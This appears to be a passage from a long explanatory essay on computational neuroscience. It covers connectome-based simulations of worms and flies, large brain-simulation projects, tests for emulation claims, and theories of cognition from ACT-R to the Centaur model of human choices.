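Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *g* is the input still acting on it, and *w* is the strength of the connection. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so the inputs must raise the voltage by 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire. *T* is 20 milliseconds and sets the speed of the leak, while *τ* is 5 milliseconds and sets how fast an input fades. Each synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to *w* if it excites the neuron and subtracts the same amount if it inhibits it.

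If one spike adds an input *g*₀ to a resting neuron at time zero, the equations give

*v*(*t*) − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ = (*g*₀/3)(e^(−*t*/20) − e^(−*t*/5))

The rise in voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.16 times *g*₀. A spike that arrives through 100 synapses has a *g*₀ of 27.5 millivolts, so it raises the voltage by only 4.3 millivolts and the neuron does not fire. The neuron's response to further inputs depends on their timing.

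| Input to a resting neuron | Highest rise in voltage | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| One spike through 100 excitatory synapses | 4.3 mV | No |
| Two such spikes, 30 ms apart | 5.7 mV | No |
| Two such spikes, 5 ms apart | 7 mV, about 8 ms after the first | Yes |
| The same two, with a spike through 50 inhibitory synapses alongside the second | 6.3 mV | No |

After firing, the neuron returns to −52 millivolts and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Shiu and colleagues repeated this calculation for about 127,400 neurons, using the same constants for each. They took most of the constants from earlier studies and adjusted only the 0.275-millivolt one themselves.

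### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm *C. elegans* shows how far a map can be from a working model. Researchers have had its wiring since 1986, but no model reproduces everything it does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons and muscles. *OpenWorm: overview and recent advances* (2018) describes how the project connects them to a model of the body in fluid or gel. The simulated worm can crawl, but when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, and it could not yet follow chemicals, seek a preferred temperature or learn. A newer model, BAAIWorm, includes sensory feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement.

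The main problem is missing data. Researchers have directly measured the electrical behavior of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so OpenWorm's builders had to estimate others from related channels in other species. Most worm neurons also seem to send graded signals instead of spikes, so an integrate-and-fire model would fit them badly.

The map itself may also leave out part of the network. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Even a perfect electron-microscope map would not show these chemical signals. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides,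 small proteins that can carry them.

Simeon and colleagues left out biological detail and trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They included no model of the senses or body, so they are a simulation rather than an emulation.

### Two models of the fly's brain

Shiu and colleagues tested their fly model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. MN9 fired in every run when the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they first shuffled the connection strengths. So the result depended on the fly's wiring, not just on the model's equations.

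The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the model's predictions. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, only 4 did. The model was therefore correct for 95 per cent of the types, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been correct for 87 per cent. The model's success in finding 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with one false positive, is more informative. Across all 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent were correct, and without this set of experiments the figure was 84 per cent.

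Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work suggested that a group of taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted instead that these neurons would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis to sugar, unless the sugar was strong. Living flies behaved as predicted.

The model missed a neuron type called Phantom, which may work by stopping another neuron from inhibiting the feeding circuit. It probably missed Phantom because neurons in the model stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides that it leaves out.

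*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers combined measured wiring maps of small regions and repeated the pattern across most of the eye, so the wiring is a regular approximation rather than a copy of one fly's. This left 734 unknown parameters, such as how fast each type of neuron responds and how strong a synapse is between two given types, which they set by training the network to estimate motion in videos.

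The training used no recordings of real neurons, so recordings could serve as an independent test. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that did best at the task with findings from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of these ten was correct on whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to light or to dark. The model also identified the known motion detectors, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding them do not detect direction.

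Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the detailed map and the training both contributed. With the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted neurons' light and dark preferences well, but not their direction preferences. A trained version with only the connections between types of neuron, not between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. But the method requires knowing what a circuit is for, and for much of the brain nobody does. Jonas and Kording's chip experiment raised the same problem.

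### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust collects on them, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes combining Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, also worked on the virtual fly.

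The brain and body models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, but the simulation uses only a few of them as controls. Two steer and another sets the forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and it describes the activity in the visual system as "decorative" because that activity barely affects what the simulated fly does. So the brain model helps decide when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but the lifelike walk comes from the trained controllers.

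Writers can easily attribute the brain model's figures to the virtual fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on an investment site, credits Eon's fly with 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues reported the same figure for their brain model's 164 predictions, and Eon's own account gives no accuracy figure for the virtual fly.

The male fly map could improve such models because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacks. The cord probably matters a great deal. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which analyses another map of a fly's brain and cord, found that sensory cells are the main influence on motor neurons in the same part of the body. A model that runs every movement from the brain omits these local loops.

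The new map also shows why a simulation built from a map with only small wiring errors could still behave wrongly. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes. These neurons affect the wiring of 12 per cent of the male's neurons, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology links them to marked differences in behaviour.

Soon after the male fly's connectome was released, people posted videos of it playing the video game Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber model had been trained heavily on one piece of music and could not play others, which suggests that it hardly used its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, and that network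 could have produced most of the behavior.

A more careful attempt came from researchers including Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus, who presented a model of movement at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), they linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to sensory neurons. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. When they activated those neurons as the digital fly walked forward, it turned. These results are better evidence than a realistic walk because they concern neural activity inside the model and test its effect on movement. The team had not yet released the model for others to examine.

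| Model | Measured | Trained or fitted | Assumed or set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Wiring and synapse counts | One number, the strength of a synapse | Identical neurons that start silent; software's estimates of which neurotransmitter each neuron uses |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Wiring of 64 cell types, and whether connections excite or inhibit | 734 properties of neurons and synapses | The same wiring repeated across the eye; simplified neurons |
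| Eon Systems | Brain wiring and body shape | Walking controllers and the visual model | How sensory events and brain signals affect the model |
| The Janelia movement model (许) | Body, nerve cord wiring and muscle connections | Remaining details, through machine learning | Not yet public |

### A worm's network in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington released an experiment that shows how little a realistic walk can prove. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. Signals from the body entered the worm network, and an artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The researchers kept the worm network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train the connecting parts until the body copied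 the steps of a real fly.

The fly walked realistically, although nobody thinks a worm's nervous system contains instructions for moving six legs. The researchers argue that a random network would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the artificial network. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that even a network of 300 neurons has enough varied activity for deep learning to map some of it to leg movements.

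The experiment doesn't quite prove this. Reviewers for *eLife* pointed out that the researchers had not tried a random network or a shuffled version of the worm's. One added that worms crawl by bending rhythmically and that walking also needs a rhythm, so the worm network might have supplied something useful. The sphinx does show that a system can walk like a fly without containing anything like a fly's brain. Similarly, Eon says that the simulated fly body from *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) walks and flies realistically under trained controllers and simple steering signals.

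Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network connected to Eon's body model in this way might produce walking. Shiu partly agreed. He said Eon's fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

This objection is much weaker against Shiu and colleagues' original brain model, which had no trained network between the neurons and the result, and which almost always stopped working when its connections were shuffled. In general, the more training a team does after adding the connectome, the less we can learn about the connectome from the final behaviour.

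One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how its makers could have discovered that the sphinx was meaningless if they had not known from the start. They could have compared its individual neurons with recordings, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with their model. The sphinx would fail this test at once, because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly.

### Why fixed connections cannot learn

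In Shiu and colleagues' model, the connection strength *w* never changes, and the other quantities fade quickly. A tenth of a second after a neuron's last input, less than 1 per cent of that input remains and the neuron's voltage is nearly back at rest. If the model then receives the same sugar input, it responds just as before. Connected neurons can keep one another active for longer, as the ring of neurons that serves as a fly's compass does, but this stores only a temporary state that is lost when the activity stops.

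A mouse that avoids a flavour two days after it fell ill needs a more lasting change. The simplest rules for plasticity make a connection stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Adding a signal *M* for something good or bad gives

Δ*w* = *η* × *M* × *a*₁ × *a*₂

where Δ*w* is the change in strength, *η* sets the speed of learning, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activities of the two neurons. If any of these is zero, nothing changes. After a bad meal the flavour neurons have already fallen quiet, so this rule could work only because the illness signal reactivates them, as Zimmerman and colleagues found. A modeller who had the mouse's connectome but not this experiment would have the right connections and still would not know when to change them.

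The formula is only an illustration, and real rules differ between types of synapse and depend on neuromodulators. Researchers cannot work out these rules from a single connectome. They have to watch synapses change in living animals and then test whether the proposed rule produces the same learning in a model. Zanichelli and colleagues' scale from simulation to emulation places a network whose connections never change at the "pure simulation" end for plasticity. The top of the scale requires connections that grow and disappear. Eon acknowledges that plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from its fly.

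The lack of learning may also make the success with the fly hard to repeat in larger animals. Mineault explains that flies' brains are very alike and their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex. A fixed map should therefore explain less of a mouse's behaviour than of a fly's, and even less of a person's.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

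Two large projects expanded their simulations faster than anyone could check them. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, using an IBM supercomputer. In 2009 he said it would be possible to build a model of a human brain within ten years. The project's best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

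Nobody had mapped the connections in that piece of cortex, so the team gave its model neurons realistic shapes, packed them together and used an algorithm to infer where they would connect. These neurons were much more detailed than integrate-and-fire ones. The model reproduced the results of several published experiments, which partly validated it. But it had no senses, body or task, so the team could not use it to test whether the simulated tissue did anything like what real tissue does in a rat.

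In 2013 the European Union launched the larger Human Brain Project, a ten-year flagship programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Markram was one of its leaders, and simulating the human brain was a central goal. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow approach and its management. The project then changed its leadership and shifted towards building tools for other researchers. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases, a platform for sharing data and models, and neuromorphic computers, but not a simulation of the human brain.

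One of the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure and warns that more biological detail does not necessarily bring more insight. That verdict seems fair if we judge the project by Markram's prediction, though it undervalues the data and software. The projects' modellers did not know which details mattered, and they lacked measurements for many of those they included. A larger computer could not fix this. Supercomputers have since run networks with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but with simplified biology. Zanichelli and colleagues treat these runs as feasibility tests. The runs show that a computer can handle that many neurons, but not whether the neurons behave like a person's.

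### Checks to demand of a claimed emulation

Anyone who says they have emulated a brain should be able to provide the following.

1. **A list of parts.** For every component, the team should say whether it measured it, borrowed it from another animal, trained it or set it by hand. This should include whatever connects the brain to the body.
2. **A level of detail and a neuron count.** A team that says "whole brain" should meet the 90 per cent threshold, and should name the biology it leaves out, such as neuropeptides or local loops in the nerve cord.
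3. **Correct predictions about individual neurons.** These should come from recordings that the team did not use to build the model. The team should also give the score for a simple guess, since "no movement" would have scored 87 per cent in the fly experiment.
4. **The right response to interference.** Silencing or stimulating a neuron should have the same effect in the model as in the animal.
5. **Results with the wrong brain.** The team should repeat all of its training with shuffled connections, a random network and another species' connectome. If the behaviour is just as good, the connectome did not produce it.
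6. **Behaviour in new situations.** The Beat Saber fly failed as soon as the music changed.
7. **Learning and internal states.** A model should change after experience as the animal does, and respond differently when it is hungry and when it is full. If it can't, the team should describe it as a model of fixed responses.
8. **Structure and activity from the same animal, where possible.** Such data are rare, but without them a mismatch could come from differences between individuals as well as from mistakes in the model.
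9. **The code and data.** Outsiders need these to run the other checks themselves.

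## Choosing a theory of cognition to build from

A builder who does not copy brain tissue can instead start from a theory of cognition. Such a theory explains how perception, memory, decision-making or awareness works, precisely enough to turn into code. The best-known theories mostly explain different abilities, so a builder can often combine them.

### Cognitive architectures

In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell complained that his field had plenty of isolated findings, each with its own small model. He wanted unified theories that would explain many findings with the same mechanisms. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) names Soar and ACT-R as the most prominent results. Both are cognitive architectures, programs that keep the same memory systems and control loop for every task while modellers change the knowledge they put in.

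ACT-R runs on if-then rules. On each cycle it compares its rules with a few small stores that hold the current goal, what the person can see and the last memory retrieved. If several rules match, ACT-R picks the one that has been most useful so far. The chosen rule then changes the goal, requests a memory or starts a movement. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so an ACT-R model predicts how long people take as well as what they do.

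Each memory also has an activation, which depends on when the person used it. Leaving out context and noise,

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ⱼ^(−0.5))

where each *t*ⱼ is the number of seconds since one use. If someone heard a name once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and *B* is −2.3. If they heard it again 10 seconds ago, the sum rises to 0.42 and *B* to −0.9. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−*B*), so the second hearing makes recall about four times as fast.

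An equation like this is useful partly because evidence can contradict it. As Orr and colleagues point out, no serious theory of cognition allows memories to become more available as time passes, or people to recall long lists better than short ones. A reliable finding of either kind would count strongly against ACT-R.

Soar is designed more to get tasks done than to match people's timing. Its rules propose actions and preferences among them. When these don't settle what to do, Soar creates a subgoal to work it out, then stores the answer as a new rule so the same difficulty doesn't recur. In 1997 a Soar system flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise. ACT-R's account of skill led to algebra tutoring software for schools.

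In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out the Common Model of Cognition, which describes what such architectures share. Its working memory connects perception, movement, a memory for facts and a memory for skills. Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on brain scans of about 200 people doing seven kinds of task. Activity in the corresponding regions fitted the Common Model's connections better than those of several alternative designs. This supports the overall layout, but not the particular rules a modeller writes inside it.

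Some newer systems borrow only part of an architecture. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* describes CogToM, which predicts the actions and false beliefs of other agents in a simple grid world. It uses instance-based learning, in which decisions draw on memories of similar situations, and it made the same types of mistake as people who watched the same agents. However, a grid world is so simple that shortcuts can look like real inferences about beliefs, and it lacks the continuous time and space of the real world.

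The main practical weakness of these architectures is that people have to write the initial rules and translate the world into symbols the rules can match. A language model can now do much of this work, and CoALA, a 2023 proposal, organizes memory and control around a language model in a similar way. The evidence for Soar or ACT-R as an account of human cognition doesn't apply to the language model inside such a system.

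### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and in parallel. In his theory, people become aware of something when it enters a small shared workspace and reaches all of these processes. The following example, with invented strengths, shows one cycle for a diner who once fell ill after eating a particular dish.

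1. Vision picks out the menu, hearing follows a friend's story, and smell detects the dish.
2. The program scores each by its intensity and its relevance to current goals, giving 0.4 for the menu, 0.5 for the story and 0.8 for the smell.
3. The smell has the highest score and passes a threshold of 0.6, so it alone enters the workspace.
4. The program broadcasts the smell to every process. Memory retrieves the illness, and planning drops the dish from the options.
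5. These results compete with the next sights and sounds, and the memory of the illness may win the following cycle.

Stan Franklin's LIDA system runs a cycle like this several times a second, and its developers have extended it to moral decisions. In 2025 Léopold Maytié and colleagues built GW-Dreamer, a learning agent that combines images with other data in a workspace and simulates actions there. It needed fewer steps in its environment than the systems they compared it with, and it still worked when they removed one of its two kinds of input.

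Stanislas Dehaene and others turned the theory into a claim about the brain, the global neuronal workspace. They expect a sudden, widespread amplification of brain activity, called ignition, when someone becomes aware of something. In experiments that flash words so briefly that people see them only some of the time, researchers have found a late burst of this kind on the trials where people see the word. But the theory doesn't specify which processes a programmer should build or how to calculate the scores, and in practice these choices decide what the system does.

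### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the hardest test of the workspace theory so far. The Cogitate Consortium tested it against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, measured by phi. Supporters of integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex, whereas workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

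The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forward and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two targets, so the researchers could compare pictures that mattered to the task with pictures that didn't. The researchers used functional MRI with 120 people and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

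| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what the person sees? | Back of the cortex. Passed. | Prefrontal cortex. Mixed: category was readable, but identity was not, and orientation showed only weakly in one method. |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. Passed on the agreed criteria, but not for orientation. | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears. Failed: the second burst was missing. |
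| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, throughout. Failed. | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly. Failed on the planned measure, but another measure found it. |

A weak signal is an unlikely explanation for the missing burst. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected pattern, but many responded when the picture appeared, and the same analysis found the pattern in 10 electrodes elsewhere. The failure of integrated information theory is a little less certain, because the relevant analysis had only 12 electrodes covering the early visual areas.

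Ferrante and colleagues could test only where and when each theory predicts brain activity, not the theory's mathematical core. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson concerns measurement, since other theories make some of the same predictions. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of both theories in mice and non-human primates. These may help because the human study had no recordings from single neurons.

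When rival theories each survive in part, a builder should treat them as collections of separate claims. The failed predictions about prefrontal cortex weaken any claim that a program organised around competition and broadcast becomes aware of things as people do. They don't show that this is a bad way to organise a program, since a computer has no prefrontal cortex. Prefrontal cortex held the category of a picture but little about its orientation, which suggests trying a workspace that broadcasts a short description and leaves the details with the process that produced them. Integrated information theory is much less useful to a builder, whatever its merits as a theory of consciousness, because it offers a way to measure networks but no procedure for perceiving, remembering or deciding.

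### Predictive processing and active inference

Workspace theory describes how results are shared but not how a sense such as touch produces them. Predictive processing offers an answer. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) says the brain may work as a hierarchy that constantly predicts its incoming signals and uses feedback to reduce its errors. In the usual version, higher levels send predictions down and lower levels send back the errors.

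Suppose someone lifts a suitcase that they expect to weigh 4 kilograms, and their arm signals 10. Let *μ* be the brain's current estimate, *m* the expected weight and *x* the signal. Each error counts for less when its source is more uncertain, so we divide it by a variance *σ*²:

change in *μ* = *k* × [(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*ₓ² − (*μ* − *m*)/*σ*ₘ²]

Suppose *k* is 0.2 and the variance is 1 for the signal and 2 for the expectation. The estimate starts at 4, so the first change is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which brings it to 5.2. The expectation now slightly counteracts the signal, and the second change is 0.2 × (4.8 − 0.6) = 0.84. The estimate settles at 8 kilograms. If the arm's signal were noisier, with a variance of 4, the estimate would settle at 6.

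Karl Friston's theory of active inference extends this to action. An animal can reduce an error by changing its estimate or by changing the world. If it expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and senses 36, it can remove the error by shivering. A goal is then a kind of expectation, and the agent chooses actions that should fulfil its expectations or reduce its uncertainty.

AXIOM, which the company Verses released in 2025, is one of the more concrete systems in this tradition. It assumes that a scene contains objects, learns how they move and interact, and plans by active inference. It learned simple video games within 10,000 steps, although Verses designed these games for the test. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues propose a broader design that combines prediction with attention, several kinds of memory and self-monitoring, but it is conceptual.

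In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a predictive network on natural images, and some of its units came to respond like neurons in the visual cortex. Neurons in many brain areas also respond more to unexpected stimuli than to expected ones. But neurons whose responses simply weaken with repetition would do this too, so the finding doesn't show that the brain calculates prediction errors.

A well-known objection is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark room. Supporters reply that animals expect to be fed and warm, so an empty room would soon surprise them. This answers the objection, but it also lets a modeller explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable expectations. A builder should therefore judge particular models, such as AXIOM, rather than the general principle.

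### The Thousand Brains theory

Jeff Hawkins and his colleagues at the company Numenta start from the cortical column, a small vertical unit that repeats across the neocortex. They suggest that each column learns whole objects by storing features at locations in a reference frame fixed to the object. The brain would therefore have thousands of models of a mug, some from touch and some from sight.

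*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) presents Monty, the first system built on this idea. Its learning modules act as columns and exchange information from any sense in a common format. Monty recognises a mug roughly as follows.

1. A sensor reports a feature, such as a curved edge, with its position and orientation.
2. Each module lists the objects and poses that would fit, perhaps a mug, a bowl or a vase.
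3. The sensor moves. Each candidate implies a different feature at the new position, so some gain evidence and others lose it.
4. Modules share their candidates in a step called voting, which can settle the matter with fewer movements.
5. If two candidates remain, Monty can move the sensor to a place where they differ, such as the handle.

*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports robust object recognition in tests, and continual learning that takes little computation. The learning rule helps because it stores new features in an object's own model instead of adjusting one large network for every object.

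The evidence in people is weaker. Neurons called grid cells represent an animal's location in a room, and brain scans show similar signals when people navigate abstract spaces, but no experiment has shown that each column learns complete objects. Hawkins and his colleagues also expect the same mechanism to handle abstract ideas, but Monty, a simple first version, has mainly learned to recognise things. The theory is specific enough to program, but its most ambitious part is untested in both brains and machines.

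### Reward learning and dopamine

A system that recognises a mug still needs some reason to pick it up. In reinforcement learning, the reason is reward, and an agent learns to predict how much reward will follow from each situation. Temporal-difference learning updates these predictions using the error

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward received, *V* is the predicted value of a situation, and *γ* makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a light comes on, and a monkey receives juice worth 1 a moment later. The monkey half expects this, so the light has a value of 0.5. Nothing follows the juice, which gives

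*δ* = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the light rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6. If *γ* is 0.9, the error when the light next comes on without warning is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54, so the surprise has started to move from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −0.6.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal the difference between expected and received reward. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted juice, they fired at the light instead, and their firing dropped if the juice did not come. Later experimenters triggered dopamine neurons artificially in rats and produced learning that would not otherwise have happened, which suggests that the signal causes learning.

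The theory covers only part of how people learn, as the two-step task shows. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe a version in which a player chooses between two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. Suppose rocket A usually goes to the red planet but lands on the purple one, where the player finds treasure. A learner that only credits the action will choose A again. A learner that plans with a model of the game will switch to B. If the purple planet is now worth 0.6 and the red one 0.4,

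value of A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

value of B = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

People mix the two strategies, and they plan less when something else occupies their working memory.

Some researchers also question dopamine's role in learning. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) says that a global signal like dopamine is probably not the main way the brain works out which synapses contributed to an outcome. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported mouse data that they thought better fitted a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to its likely causes. Learning from delayed food poisoning is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the temporal-difference account. In that version, the error passes value back one step at a time, whereas Zimmerman and colleagues' mice linked the illness directly to the flavour.

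This theory has had the most success in machines, though builders still have to decide what should count as a reward. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to reach expert level at backgammon in the early 1990s. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. It learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples.

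### Built-in knowledge of objects and people

Learning from reward alone can be slow. In *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues noted that DeepMind's Atari system trained for about 900 hours on each game, while the people it was compared with practised for about two. They proposed that people start with useful knowledge. Infants expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, and they expect people to have goals and pursue them efficiently. Children then build causal models of the world from reusable parts.

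A programmer can represent knowledge of objects as a rough physics simulator. To judge whether a stack of blocks will fall, the program runs the simulator several times with slightly different starting positions. If the stack falls in seven runs out of ten, the program estimates a 70 per cent chance that it will fall. The program can also infer people's goals from their actions. For example, a guest who wants tea might walk past the coffee to the tea nine times in ten, while a guest who wants coffee might do so once in ten. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that a guest who walks to the tea wants tea is 90 per cent.

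In 2015, Lake demonstrated a program that treated a handwritten character as a sequence of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it failed to pick out another copy 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people.

Infants look longer at events that seem impossible, such as one solid object passing through another, which supports the proposal. Psychologists still disagree about whether this shows knowledge of objects or only a reaction to an unusual sight. Fellous and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI should begin with concepts such as space, time and quantity. AXIOM benefits from assuming that the world contains objects. But in 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta found that V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of videos, distinguished possible from impossible events without any built-in notion of an object.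 So even if a machine needs this knowledge, a programmer may not have to supply it.

### Centaur, or prediction without a theory

A builder could also skip theory and train a machine to predict what people do. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, and called the collection Psych-101. They then added a small set of weights to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained them to predict each choice, keeping the model's original 70 billion weights fixed.

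The researchers scored models by negative log-likelihood, which is −ln(*p*) when a model gave probability *p* to what the person chose. Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. On participants whose data was left out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64 per cent), specialised cognitive models 0.56 (about 57 per cent) and Llama without the extra training 0.58 (about 56 per cent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better on a two-step task about magic carpets, though it had trained only on the version with spaceships.

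In terms of the emulation debate, this is evidence that Centaur is a simulation, and Binz and colleagues describe turning the model into a theory as the next step. But they suggest that fine-tuning made Centaur more like the brain, because its internal activity then predicted brain scans better. Critics have tested how far the likeness goes.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur with simple changes that would expose human limits. According to the *Science* article quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and would give reaction times of 1 millisecond. Bowers and colleagues argue in a commentary, also called *Centaur*, that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human cognition. Their objection is to Centaur as an account of people, since recalling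 256 digits would be an advantage in a general-purpose machine.

Other critics removed the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in a person's previous choices. It beat specialised models even with no task described, but did worse than them on some tasks without the choice history. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) went further, on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best:

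| What Centaur received | Result |
|---|---|
| No instructions, only the account of what happened | Beat the cognitive models on all four tasks |
| Nothing but the choices themselves | Beat the cognitive models on two of the four |
| An instruction always to output J | Beat the cognitive models on all four, though following the instruction would have ruined its score |

The J test is weaker than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and the text showed that they did not always press J, so a good predictor should ignore the instruction. The version with only the choices is more damaging, because nothing in it identifies the problem a person was trying to solve. However, Centaur did best with the original text, so it uses the task to some extent. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that four tasks do not refute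 the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave five other language models a description of the two-step task and examples of its rewards, without training them on Psych-101. They predicted a person's choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is approximate, because the researchers estimated these models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, while Centaur's came directly from the model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, on a version of the two-step task outside the training data, where a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 0.26 and Centaur scored 0.46. If such different models can all fit the task, a good fit is little evidence of how people do it.

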